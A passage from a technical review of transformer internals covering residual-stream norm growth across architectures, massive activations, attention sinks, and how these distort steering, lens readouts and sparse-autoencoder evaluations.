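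$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{norm}(x_l)}{\sqrt{\ell+1}}\right).$$

Later blocks receive smaller inputs and tend to write less, but the stream is still a plain sum. Srivastava and Kanan used the design as a comparison in models they trained.

The output normalization of Peri-LN and Gemma 2 instead controls the write directly:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \mathrm{norm}_{\text{out}}\big(F_l(\mathrm{norm}(x_l))\big).$$

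The stream remains a plain sum. If all the output gains were equal, the norm would grow between $\sqrt{n}$ and $n$, depending on how closely the blocks' outputs align. But the gains are learned and can be larger in later blocks. Gemma-2-2B had the least growth of Dhor and Chen's three models, as expected from this design, though the models differ in many other ways.

Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters and 52 layers, normalizes outputs and also shrinks the stream as it goes. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the company Reflection, calls the second step a depth-scaled residual connection. If $h_n$ is the $n$th term to enter the stream, then

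$$x_n = \sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}}\;x_{n-1} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\,h_n = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\sum_{t=1}^{n} h_t .$$

When the $n$ terms are perpendicular and equally long, the norm of their sum grows like $\sqrt{n}$, so dividing by $\sqrt{n}$ keeps it constant. If the terms were fully aligned, the norm would still grow like $\sqrt{n}$ after the division.

At any depth, Beam's stream is a plain sum of writes multiplied by a single factor, which the next normalization removes. With the same weights, Beam would compute almost exactly the same function without the rescaling. Beam is thus a released model that illustrates Mazaheri's argument, with $a_n = 1/\sqrt{n}$. Direct logit attribution still works if the analyst includes the common factor. Reflection also stores the stream in 32-bit precision, which protects small writes from the rounding that 16-bit formats cause.

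Figliolia and Millidge's norm-agnostic network makes each block's influence independent of the stream's length. Let $\rho_l$ be the stream's root mean square and $\bar{x}_l = x_l/\rho_l$ the normalized stream. The update has the form

$$x_{l+1} = \rho_l\big(\bar{x}_l + f_l^{\perp}(\bar{x}_l)\big),$$

where $f_l^{\perp}$ is the part of the block's output perpendicular to the stream. They removed the parallel part because it had caused the exponential growth in their earlier attempt and adds length without changing direction. They also give the perpendicular part a standard length, then multiply it by a learned number and by an input-dependent factor between 0 and 1.

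In experiments, standard models reached norms up to 120 times larger than those of the norm-agnostic models. The norm-agnostic models also trained better, with the largest gains in the deepest models. The update expands to $x_l + \rho_l f_l^{\perp}(\bar{x}_l)$, so the stream is still a sum of writes if each write includes the factor $\rho_l$. But changing an early write now changes the length of every later write directly, in addition to changing what later blocks compute. An analysis that freezes the scale of the final normalization would miss this effect.

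Srivastava and Kanan's own design, LayerRoPE, increases the growth of the stream. It replaces each layer's separate gains with shared vectors that it scales and rotates according to depth, both where a block reads from the stream and where it writes to it. In training, the models learned to reduce what blocks read and amplify what they write. At 1.3 billion parameters, this increased the variance of the stream by a factor of 4 to 100, yet LayerRoPE needed an estimated 3.4 times less compute than pre-norm to reach the same loss.

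The same study varied depth from 48 to 512 layers in small, narrow models. Models with layer-norm scaling or output normalization got worse beyond 96 layers, those with ordinary pre-norm stopped improving after 256, and those with LayerRoPE improved almost steadily throughout. The comparison did not include Beam's rescaling or the norm-agnostic design, so it cannot show that letting the stream grow is better than every way of limiting growth, but it does show that growth is not harmful in itself. Designs that limit growth and designs that allow it both regulate how strongly each block reads and writes at its depth.

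### Several streams

Hyper-connections replace the single stream with a few parallel ones. Stack these as the rows of a matrix $X_l$. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the update as

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l\,F_l(A_l X_l).$$

The weights in $A_l$ combine the streams into one input for the block, $C_l$ distributes the block's output among them, and $B_l$ mixes the streams with one another. In the original version, $B_l$ could be any matrix. *mHC* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) found that an unconstrained $B_l$ destroys the unaltered path from early layers to late ones and makes training severely unstable. The paper's fix, which DeepSeek-V4 uses, requires the entries of $B_l$ to be non-negative and each row and column to sum to one.

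The plain sum does not hold for any single stream, because $B_l$ moves content between them. With two streams and

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

in every layer, a write that starts entirely in one stream is split about 55 to 45 after ten mixing steps. The sum does hold in a weaker form for all the streams together. Since every column of $B_l$ sums to one, mixing leaves their total unchanged, and each block adds its write to that total with a weight equal to the sum of the entries in $C_l$. An analyst could therefore still track the total exactly. But a block reads the combination $A_l X_l$, which generally differs from the total, so a write's share of the total doesn't determine what later blocks receive.

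*Ablate and Rescue* (2026) notes that most interpretability methods assume one stream and do not naturally extend to models that route content among several. It proposes disabling streams during a run and testing whether a controlled intervention restores the lost behaviour. This can establish what a stream does, but it requires many runs, whereas additivity in an ordinary transformer gives a first decomposition without extra runs.

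### Attention over depth

Attention Residuals are the largest departure from the plain sum. In the full version, each block's input is a weighted average of the embedding $v_0$ and all earlier writes $v_i$:

$$h_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{i\to l}\, v_i, \qquad \alpha_{i\to l} = \mathrm{softmax}_i\big(w_l \cdot \mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_i)\big).$$

The vector $w_l$ is learned separately for each block. An average cannot be longer than its longest term, so the input doesn't grow by accumulation as layers are added. A block can also nearly remove an earlier write from its input by giving it a weight near zero. In a plain pre-norm model, a block can't do this without writing the negative of that earlier write.

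Storing every write takes a lot of memory in large models. To reduce this, the Kimi Team divides the blocks into groups, adds up the writes within each group, and applies the attention only to the group totals, the embedding and the current group's partial sum. Using about eight groups kept most of the benefit. The grouped version matched the loss of a standard model trained with 1.25 times as much compute.

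Large models now use Attention Residuals. Kimi (2026) reports that Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, is built on them. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that uses the grouped version, with four layers per group.

The model still adds writes within a group, but it takes a weighted average across groups, and different blocks weight the same group differently. Direct logit attribution remains exact for a completed run if the analyst multiplies each write by its group's weight in the final average. Predictions about removing a write become less reliable because the weights depend on the writes. Suppose three groups have scores of 2, 0 and 0, which give weights of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. If a researcher replaces the first group's total with zeros, its score drops to 0 and all three weights become 0.33. The other two groups now count about three times as much, although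 none of their blocks has changed its output. This resembles the self-repair that normalization causes, but here a softmax also changes the balance between the remaining contributions and the removed one.

Steering also needs a different procedure. In a plain transformer, a vector added to the stream stays there. With Attention Residuals, $h_l$ is only the input to one block, so a vector added to it can affect later blocks only through what that block writes. To make the change persist, a researcher has to add the vector to a partial sum or group total, where it may also change the attention weights.

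### Comparing results between layers

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a refusal vector works better at layer 10 or layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, and adds it with length 20 at each. If the stream has norm 100 at layer 10, it has norm of about 375 at layer 40. The vector's length is then 20% of the stream's norm at layer 10 and about 5% at layer 40, so it disturbs the next block much more at layer 10. But the vector enters the final sum with length 20 both times, so its direct contribution to the logits is the same apart from differences in the final scale. Using the same length at both layers is therefore right for comparing direct effects on the output, but comparing effects on the next block requires adding the same fraction of the stream's norm at each layer. Readers can't tell which comparison a table makes if it lists only the coefficient $\alpha$.

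The effect of a given $\alpha$ at different depths also depends on the vector. An average difference between two sets of streams tends to get longer as the streams do, so the same $\alpha$ may add a similar share of the stream at each depth. A vector rescaled to unit length does not grow with the streams. In Beam, the model also shrinks any added vector, so one added halfway through the blocks reaches the end with about 71% of its length.

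SAE coefficients have the same problem, since each SAE expresses them in the units of its own layer. A "deception" feature with a coefficient of 15 at layer 40 may make up no more of the stream than one with a coefficient of 4 at layer 10. Growth can also change the features themselves. If the stream's norm is $s$ times larger, the squared reconstruction error is $s^2$ times larger, but the sparsity penalty is only $s$ times larger. Researchers who use the same penalty weight $\lambda$ at every layer therefore penalize active features less, relative to the error, in later layers, and the SAEs there tend to be less sparse. They can avoid this by rescaling the streams to a standard size before training, and by comparing the fraction of variance explained instead of the raw error.

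Lens readouts are less affected, because the final normalization removes the stream's scale. The logit lens and the J-lens give the same ranking after Mazaheri's rescaling. A tuned lens does not, because its learned offset stays fixed when the stream's norm grows, so researchers would have to retrain it. Even when the ranking is unchanged, lens scores at two depths are not necessarily fully comparable, because the meaning of a direction may also change between layers.

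Even the choice of score can change the layer at which a concept seems most visible. In a 64-layer Qwen model, Mazaheri measured how much more visible a passage's language became in the J-lens when the task required the model to use that language. The increase peaked at layer 26 when measured by percentile rank in the vocabulary, but at layer 41 when measured by the logarithm of the rank. In a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, percentile rank hardly distinguishes first place from twenty-fifth, so it compresses differences where the concept is most visible. An auditor who reports the layer at which a concept becomes readable should check that both scores give the same layer.

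## Massive activations and attention sinks

In most transformers, the residual stream at the first token, and sometimes at a full stop or a line break, jumps to a very large norm in an early layer instead of following the usual growth with depth. It stays there through most of the model and drops back near the end. Almost all of the extra norm comes from a handful of coordinates, whose values researchers call massive activations. By a common definition, a massive activation is larger than 100 and at least 1,000 times the median magnitude in its layer. Small models show the same pattern at lower values, as McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) note in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*.

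Tokens with massive activations are usually also attention sinks, so later tokens attend heavily to them regardless of their meaning. Massive activations fit the idea of additive storage better than almost anything else in the residual stream, but they carry very little information about the text.

### Written early, cancelled late

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) tracks the largest coordinates of the stream through Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and compares them with what each block writes. One or two early blocks write the extreme values. In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 blocks, block 4 writes them. The middle blocks' writes to the same coordinates are two to three orders of magnitude smaller, so the values hardly change. Block 62 then writes values of about the same size with the opposite sign, and the stream returns to normal.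 Qwen3 8B, which has 72 blocks, shows the same pattern, with the jump at block 14 and the cancellation at blocks 70 and 72.

Elhage and colleagues found only hints that blocks delete earlier writes. Here, one block removes what another wrote 58 blocks earlier. It can do this without reading the magnitude of the earlier write, probably because that magnitude is nearly the same on every input.

### How a feed-forward block writes a value of 1,000

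The feed-forward blocks in these models have a gating step:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h)\odot (W_{\text{up}}h)\big), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

SiLU returns roughly $z$ when $z$ is large and positive, and roughly zero when $z$ is large and negative. Sun and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B, for the tokens with massive activations, SiLU changes its input very little. If it changed nothing, each neuron would multiply two weighted sums of the same input, and output coordinate $k$ would be a quadratic function of $h$:

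$$\mathrm{FFN}(h)_k \approx h^\top S_k\, h .$$

The matrix $S_k$ depends only on the weights. For the few coordinates that become massive, one eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ of $S_k$ is far larger than all the others, and its eigenvector $s$ is nearly the same for each of these coordinates. Since the normalized stream has length $\sqrt{d}$, the formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{FFN}(h)_k \approx \lambda_k (s\cdot h)^2 = \lambda_k\, d\cos^2\theta ,$$

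where $\theta$ is the angle between $h$ and the trigger direction $s$. With $d = 4{,}096$, a random input has a $\cos^2\theta$ of about 1/4,096, so the block writes about $\lambda_k$. An input with a cosine of 0.5 makes it write 1,024 times as much. A moderate alignment is therefore enough to produce an extreme value. The shared direction also explains why the massive coordinates always appear together and in nearly fixed proportions, since a better alignment multiplies them all by the same factor.

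*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption about SiLU in six models and found that only Llama 2 7B roughly satisfies it. The vectors before and after SiLU had a cosine similarity of 0.97 in Llama 2 7B, compared with 0.30 in QwQ-32B and 0.23 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

Mao and colleagues' own explanation starts from a single coordinate of the block's normalized input, which is coordinate 894 in Llama-3.2-1B. In one sequence of random tokens, its value was 8.8 at the first token and between −0.8 and 1.1 at the other four. They then gave the block random vectors. It wrote massive activations when they put the largest value in coordinate 894, but not when they put it in either of two other coordinates. They proved that as the value $x$ of one input coordinate grows, the block's output approaches $x^2 y^*$, where the weights alone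 determine the vector $y^*$. This does not require SiLU to resemble the identity, because a large $x$ switches off only about half the neurons, those whose gate weight on that coordinate is negative, and the others still multiply two quantities that grow with $x$.

In both accounts, then, the output grows with the square of the input's alignment with one direction. Mao and colleagues identify that direction as a coordinate axis and correct the description of which neurons contribute. They do not explain why training leads to that coordinate rather than another, and they note that in a few models the effect is spread over several coordinates.

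### Why the first token triggers it

Sun and colleagues placed every vocabulary token in first position in seven models. Between 98.4% and 99.93% of the tokens produced massive activations there, but they rarely did so in later positions. The position therefore triggers the activations, whatever the token means.

The first token can attend only to itself, so all its attention weights are 1. Each attention block therefore applies a fixed matrix to the token's normalized stream, whatever the prompt. Training can shape these matrices to turn nearly any embedding towards $s$. Most of the exceptions are rare characters from scripts with little training text. Training has barely moved their embeddings from their random starting values, so it has had little opportunity to adapt them to the matrices.

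Full stops and line breaks reach the trigger direction in a similar way. Their embeddings are almost parallel to the learned gain of the first normalization steps, so they have unusually large norms after normalization. As a result, many early heads at these positions attend mostly to the token itself, and the model processes the token almost as if it came first in the sequence.

### From a massive activation to an attention sink

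Take a stream with 4,096 coordinates, two of which are 1,000 and −600, while the rest have magnitude 1. Its norm is

$$\sqrt{1000^2 + 600^2 + 4094} \approx 1168 ,$$

and its root mean square is 1,168/64, or about 18.25. RMSNorm with a gain of one turns 1,000 into 54.8, −600 into −32.9 and every other coordinate into ±0.055. Without the two massive values, the other coordinates would have stayed close to ±1, so the massive values shrink everything else in the next block's input by a factor of 18.

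Now take a second token with the same two massive values and unrelated signs in all the other coordinates. The products of the ordinary coordinates mostly cancel, so the cosine similarity of the two streams is about

$$\frac{1000^2+600^2}{1000^2+600^2+4094} \approx 0.997 .$$

Two tokens with massive activations therefore give the next block almost identical inputs, even if they have nothing else in common. Sun and colleagues observed this in Llama 2 7B, where the residual streams of such tokens differ before block 4 and have similarities close to 1 after it.

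An attention head computes the key of such a token as

$$k = W_K h \approx 54.8\, w_1 - 32.9\, w_2 ,$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the two columns of $W_K$ for the massive coordinates. The key is practically the same on every prompt, so training can arrange a head's queries to match it. Suppose a token can attend to 100 positions, and the first position's score is 7 higher than each of the other 99. Since $e^7$ is about 1,097, the first token receives 1,097/(1,097 + 99), or 92% of the attention. Not every head works this way. In some, the queries lie closer to the keys of ordinary tokens, and attention depends on the content.

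The example leaves out the learned gain, which can change the result considerably. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found gains as low as 0.006 on coordinates prone to extreme values, compared with an average near 1. A gain of 0.006 would reduce 54.8 to 0.33, and the ordinary coordinates would then determine most of the key. Those ordinary coordinates would still be 18 times smaller than normal, so the massive values would mainly shrink the token's whole vector. Whether a head receives a constant vector or a very small one depends on the gains applied before it.

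### Training models with one and not the other

Sun and colleagues trained many versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model to find out whether the two phenomena depend on each other. They report training each version on 100 billion tokens, but the settings they list, 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens, would total only 10 billion. They counted a head as a sink head if some position in the first half of a 64-token sequence received more than 30% of the attention on average. The sink ratio is the share of such heads. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

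| Version | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm baseline, head dimension 128 | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Sandwich normalization | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| Sandwich normalization, QKNorm variant | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| DynamicTanh | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |
| Head dimension 32 | 829 | 27.9% | 10.5 |
| Head dimension 8 | 291 | 4.1% | 11.3 |
| Gate for each channel, computed from the stream | 202 | 4.5% | 10.0 |
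| Gate for each head, computed from the stream | 186 | 6.4% | 10.1 |
| Gate for each channel, same on all inputs | 1,922 | 42.2% | 10.1 |
| No weight decay | 12,275 | 33.8% | 10.4 |
| Loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 38,470 | 13.0% | 10.1 |

Sandwich normalization, which Peri-LN and Gemma 2 use, reduced the largest activation by 86% but hardly changed the sink ratio. With a gain of one, its output normalization would keep every write at or below $\sqrt{4096} = 64$ in any coordinate. Massive activations nearly disappeared in the QKNorm variant, which applies the normalization of an attention block's input only to queries and keys. DynamicTanh replaces normalization with a function of each coordinate separately, $\gamma\tanh(\alpha x)+\beta$, so an extreme value in one coordinate can no longer shrink the others. Massive activations again nearly disappeared, but there were more sinks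 than in the baseline. The model still used the first token as a fixed reference point without extreme values to mark it.

Head dimension affected sinks more than any normalization choice did. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the geometry of small heads, which have little room to separate the sink's key from all the others. The smaller heads in the table also gave the model less total attention capacity. But when the researchers held that total fixed and divided it among 512 heads of dimension 8, the sink ratio was still only 11.0%.

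The feed-forward design mattered less than the quadratic mechanism would suggest. A model whose feed-forward blocks were single linear layers had a largest activation of 688 and a sink ratio of 58.9%. In a model with only attention blocks, the figures were 637 and 73.9%. Gated blocks make massive activations efficiently, but they aren't the reason models have them, since these two models built up extreme values over many layers without gated blocks.

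Sun and colleagues conclude that a model can lose either its massive activations or its attention sinks without getting worse at predicting text. But Qiu and colleagues found that DynamicTanh made their 2-billion-parameter models worse. Training was stable only at a low learning rate, and the final loss was 0.259 higher, which raises perplexity by about 30%. The two studies' models differ in size and training recipe, and nobody has yet explained the discrepancy. The studies agree on gated attention, which slightly lowered the loss in Qiu and colleagues' models.

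### Which causes which

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes sinks as a consequence of massive activations. Shi and colleagues found that in Qwen3-4B the first token's stream becomes massive in layer 7 and afterwards points in almost the same direction on every input, and that strong sinks appear in layer 8. They conclude that this collapse of the representation, rather than the softmax, produces the sink. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) also attributes sinks to massive activations.

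This claim describes many trained models well, but the ablations show that it is not true in general, because the DynamicTanh model had more sinks than the baseline and almost no massive activations. Mao and colleagues changed only coordinate 894 at the first token of Llama-3.2-1B. When they made its value strongly negative, the massive activations vanished, and the first token's average share of attention in the next layer fell from 89% to 46%. The remaining 46% does not necessarily indicate a sink, because the first token can attend only to itself and the next few tokens have few alternatives.

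Anand, Cappellazzo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs*, studied speech recognition models built on Llama 3.2, in which some tokens in the middle of the input had become sinks during fine-tuning. They changed tokens' directions while keeping their norms fixed. Turning one of these sink tokens towards an ordinary neighbour removed both the sink and the massive activations, and turning an ordinary token towards the first token's direction created both. So in these models, sinks and massive activations depend on the token's direction.

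The result may not hold for older model designs. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that holding three massive coordinates at zero or their median disrupts the sink very specifically in Llama-3-8B, while GPT-2 and Pythia, which use LayerNorm, produce the sink by other means. That test used only eight sequences.

Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, argue for the reverse direction of cause, from sinks to massive activations, by way of the gradients that update the weights in training. Attention weights also determine how gradients flow back. If $g_t$ is the gradient at a head's output for token $t$, the gradient at the value vector of token $s$ is

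$$\nabla_{v_s} = \sum_{t\ge s} a_{ts}\, g_t .$$

When thousands of later tokens attend to the first token, their gradients add up at that token. In the models that Chen and colleagues measured, the first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average for other early tokens. The derivative of RMSNorm is smaller when the residual stream vector has a larger norm, so less of this gradient gets through. In the worked example, the massive values reduce it about 18-fold. Chen and colleagues think models learn massive activations because these activations reduce the gradient.

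Chen and colleagues tested the idea by changing only the backward pass when training a model with 0.3 billion parameters. They weakened the gradients flowing back through short value vectors, which sink tokens usually have. The trained model had much smaller massive activations and kept most of its sinks. An account based only on the forward pass would not predict this. However, they trained only Llama-like models with at most a billion parameters.

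McClendon and colleagues found further support in a 51-million-parameter model. Removing single large coordinates at the sink token changed the gradient roughly in inverse proportion to the token's root mean square. Removing the largest coordinate changed the root mean square by only about 5%, so in this model the damping comes from many coordinates together. The peak size of a massive activation also varied with weight decay $\lambda$ roughly as $\lambda^{-1/2}$, so halving the decay would raise the peak by about 40%. This fits the tripling that Sun and colleagues observed without weight decay.

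One ablation result is hard to reconcile with the gradient account. When the training loss covered only late positions, the sink ratio dropped to 13% and the largest activation rose tenfold. If sinks create the pressure that massive activations relieve, fewer sinks should have meant smaller activations. The comparison may be misleading, because the sink ratio comes from 64-token sequences and these models had learned to predict only from much longer contexts.

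Much of the disagreement comes from using "cause" in two senses. In a trained Llama-type model, the massive activation is part of the mechanism that produces the sink, and removing it weakens the sink. During training, a model can develop sinks without massive activations, and the sinks may be part of the reason massive activations grow.

This connection is easier to see in models that mix two kinds of attention. Linear attention replaces the comparison between all pairs of tokens with a running summary of fixed size, and many recent models use it in most layers, with full attention in the rest. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, found that the largest activations in such models peak just before each full attention layer. In one model, layer 11 wrote the extreme value to a token, the full attention in layer 12 used that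 token as a sink, and layer 12 then cancelled most of the value. When Su and colleagues trained small models with the full attention layer at a different depth, the peak moved with it. This would be expected whether massive activations cause sinks or sinks cause massive activations, because a peak just before the full attention layer could both supply the sink's key and dampen the gradient that comes back from the sink.

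### What a sink is for

Softmax weights sum to one, so a head cannot attend to nothing. If it has nothing useful to add, it can put its attention on a token whose value vector is close to zero. In the earlier example, the sink received 92% of the attention, so the head wrote about 8% of the average of the other tokens' values. If the sink's score were only 2 higher than the others, it would receive 7%, and the head would write nearly the full average. A token can therefore use the sink to scale a head's output up or down by changing its query. Qiu and colleagues describe both sinks and extreme coordinates as values that contribute little themselves and rescale everything else through normalization.

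In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) proved that softmax transformers cannot solve some tasks without attention sinks. In the task used for the proof, each sequence starts with a contentless marker and contains one trigger token. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the marker. At every other position, it must output zero. For any $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ above zero, if a model with one softmax attention layer has a small enough worst-case error, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ it gives the marker at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the attention at every position except the trigger.

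The proof works by contradiction. If the model gave noticeable attention to an ordinary token at a position where it must output zero, it could get the right answer only if the value matrix mapped that token to almost nothing. But the same matrix has to preserve the token's content, because the token counts towards the average at the trigger. The matrix cannot do both, so the model's attention has to go to the marker.

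For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that some layer has a sink at some position. With ReLU attention, whose weights do not have to sum to one, Ran-Milo constructed a model that solves the task exactly and gives the marker no attention. Small trained models likewise developed strong sinks with softmax and none with ReLU. This contradicts Shi and colleagues' view that softmax is not responsible for sinks. But the theorem applies only to bare attention layers on one artificial task, and Ran-Milo does not claim that every architecture needs sinks.

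Some attention heads in real models do something similar to this task. Ran-Milo points to a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token, and another in Llama 2 7B that is active on code but not on ordinary prose.

If sinks serve as a gate, an explicit gate should make them unnecessary. Gated attention multiplies a head's output by a learned factor that depends on the current token's stream:

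$$\text{output}_i = g(h_i) \odot \sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}v_j .$$

When Sun and colleagues added such gates, the sink ratio fell from 46% to about 5%. A gate that was the same on every input only lowered it to 42%, so the gate must respond to the context to have a large effect. The gate's position also matters. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which gating the value vectors instead reduced the largest activation from 1,053 to 125, but the first token still received about 30% of the attention.

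Sun and colleagues also think sinks help a model focus on nearby words. The sink heads they studied mostly attend to recent tokens when active, and a head that can discard attention can ignore distant text. Their main evidence is the low sink ratio after training only on late positions, but this evidence has the weakness already described. Barbero and colleagues, as summarized by McClendon and colleagues, propose that sinks keep a deep model from mixing its tokens together until they all look alike. A head that often does nothing would also have this effect, so the proposals are compatible.

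### Which models have them

Massive activations and attention sinks occur together in Llama 2 and 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, including the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, where two coordinates of the first token exceed 1,000. Qiu and colleagues found both in DeepSeek-V3. Mao and colleagues found massive activations in Ministral 3 3B.

Two newer designs largely avoid them. Qwen3-Next has gated attention. Its sinks are weak, and Qiu and colleagues measured a largest activation of only 38.5. GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, adds a learned number $b$ to the softmax of each head:

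$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b}+\sum_{k\le i} e^{s_{ik}}},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the score of position $j$. The weights on real tokens can now sum to less than one. Real tokens no longer act as sinks, and their massive activations are gone too. Both models still have coordinates that are unusually large at nearly every token, which is a separate phenomenon.

Gating doesn't always remove the pattern completely. Su and colleagues examined 12 released models from the Qwen3.5, Kimi Linear, Nemotron-H and Zamba2 families, with up to 397 billion parameters. All had peaks before their full attention layers, including the Qwen3.5 models, whose full attention is gated. The peaks varied widely in size between models.

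The evidence on models with Attention Residuals conflicts. In the small pilot experiment in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, the grouped version lowered the average largest activation from 97.9 to 38.9 but left the sinks about as strong. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) found that the design made both sinks and extreme values worse in a model based on Llama-3.2-1B. Neither result is strong evidence about Kimi K3, which is over a thousand times larger and also uses linear attention.

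### What addition preserves and normalization hides

Massive activations fit the shared-channel description in almost every detail. One block writes a value, dozens of blocks leave it unchanged, many heads read it, and a late block removes it. But the value is nearly the same on every prompt, and it carries little information beyond marking a token as the first or a delimiter. Sun and colleagues call massive activations implicit parameters, and GPT-OSS supports this description, since a learned number per head can replace them. Part of the stream is therefore a constant that the model recomputes for every input, and an auditor should not look for meaning in it.

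The model still depends on the constant. In six small hybrid models, Su and colleagues set the first token's four largest coordinates to zero before each full attention layer. Average accuracy on ten tasks fell from 51.6% to 29.4%. Zeroing four random coordinates instead made little difference in the two models where they tried it. Much of the drop remained when they held the normalization factor fixed, so the large values do more than shrink the token's other coordinates. An auditor who ablates a direction that overlaps with these coordinates could damage the whole model and mistake the damage for evidence about the concept under study.

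The token's other content remains in the stream. In the worked example, the ordinary coordinates keep their size of 1 throughout, but every block receives them 18 times smaller until a late block cancels the massive values. The next block then receives them at full strength. Before that cancellation, a linear probe on the raw stream can still read them as easily as before, even though the model can barely use them. Direct logit attribution at such a token also remains exact, but it may list two very large contributions with opposite signs, one from the block that writes the massive values and one from the block that cancels them, and neither is informative alone.

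Steering vectors are also smaller relative to the stream at these tokens. In the example, a vector of length 20 is 31% of the norm of an ordinary stream (64) but only 1.7% of the norm at the massive token (1,168). Adding the same vector at every position therefore barely changes the stream at the first one.

Auditors can most easily go wrong when they average over positions. Suppose an auditor computes a steering vector by subtracting the average stream of 100-token deceptive answers from that of 50-token honest ones, and each text has one massive token. The first massive coordinate contributes 1000/50 = 20 to the honest average and 1000/100 = 10 to the deceptive one, so the steering vector has a 10 in that coordinate only because the texts differ in length. For the same reason, it has a −6 in the second massive coordinate. Leaving out the first token removes most of this error, but the auditor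 also has to check the norms at full stops and line breaks. The same few tokens also distort the scores of sparse autoencoders.

Attention maps need similar care because a token is usually not relevant just because it is the first one and a head gives it 92% of its attention. Multiplying each attention weight by the length of the corresponding value vector gives a better idea of which tokens contributed to what the head writes to the residual stream.

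## What massive activations do to sparse autoencoders

Researchers usually judge a sparse autoencoder (SAE) by the share of the stream's variance it reproduces. They often choose features for closer study by removing one at a time and ranking them by how much the model's predictions get worse. Massive activations can make both measurements misleading. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs that reproduced 99.96% of the variance but missed a third of the variance outside a single direction. Most of the features at the top of the importance ranking did not reappear when they trained the same SAE from a different random start.

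### One direction with most of the variance

The first principal component (PC1) of a set of activations is the direction along which they vary most. A few tokens with massive activations are enough to determine it. The stream in the earlier example has 4,096 coordinates of magnitude 1. If one token in 100 has values of 1,000 and −600 in two of them, the variance along the direction of these tokens is about 0.01 · 0.99 · (1000² + 600²), or 13,500. All the other directions together have a variance of about 4,100, so PC1 accounts for 77% of the total.

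Delisle and Tan measured PC1's share of the variance in the middle layer of ten models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families. It ranged from 70% in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B. In Pythia-160M, the share rose from 5% at the embedding to 93% by layer 3, while in untrained copies it never rose above about 5%.

PC1 acts mostly as a constant, like the massive values behind it. When Delisle and Tan replaced each token's PC1 value in GPT-2 with the average over all tokens, the loss rose from 3.93 to 4.73, but it hardly changed when they used the average for tokens at the same position. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44 with the overall average and was still 4.44 with the position average, probably because the model's massive activations are not confined to the first token.

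For each model they trained several SAEs, usually five, on 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text in passages of at most 128 tokens. The SAEs for one model differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. All were TopK SAEs, which *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) proposed for language models. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest coefficients at each token (here $k = 64$) and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty on the size of the coefficients. Each dictionary had four times as many features as the stream has coordinates.

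### The dominance factor

Let $w$ be PC1's share of the variance. Let $E$ be the fraction of all variance that an SAE fails to reproduce, $E_1$ the fraction it misses along PC1, and $E_{\text{rest}}$ the fraction it misses in all other directions. Squared errors in perpendicular directions add up, so

$$E = w\,E_1 + (1-w)\,E_{\text{rest}} .$$

An SAE reproduces PC1 almost perfectly, because an error there costs the most. In Delisle and Tan's SAEs, less than 0.3% of the total error lay along PC1. Setting $E_1$ to zero gives

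$$E_{\text{rest}} \approx \frac{E}{1-w} .$$

The usual score thus understates the error outside PC1 by a factor of $1/(1-w)$, which Delisle and Tan call the dominance factor. For GPT-2, with $w = 0.97$, the factor is about 33. On test text, $w$ was slightly lower and the factor was 31.7.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Unexplained overall | Unexplained outside PC1 | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
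| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 31.7 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 2.04% | 11.3% | 5.5 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 1.03% | 14.9% | 14.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 26.4 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.28% | 28.4% | 22.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 30.6 |
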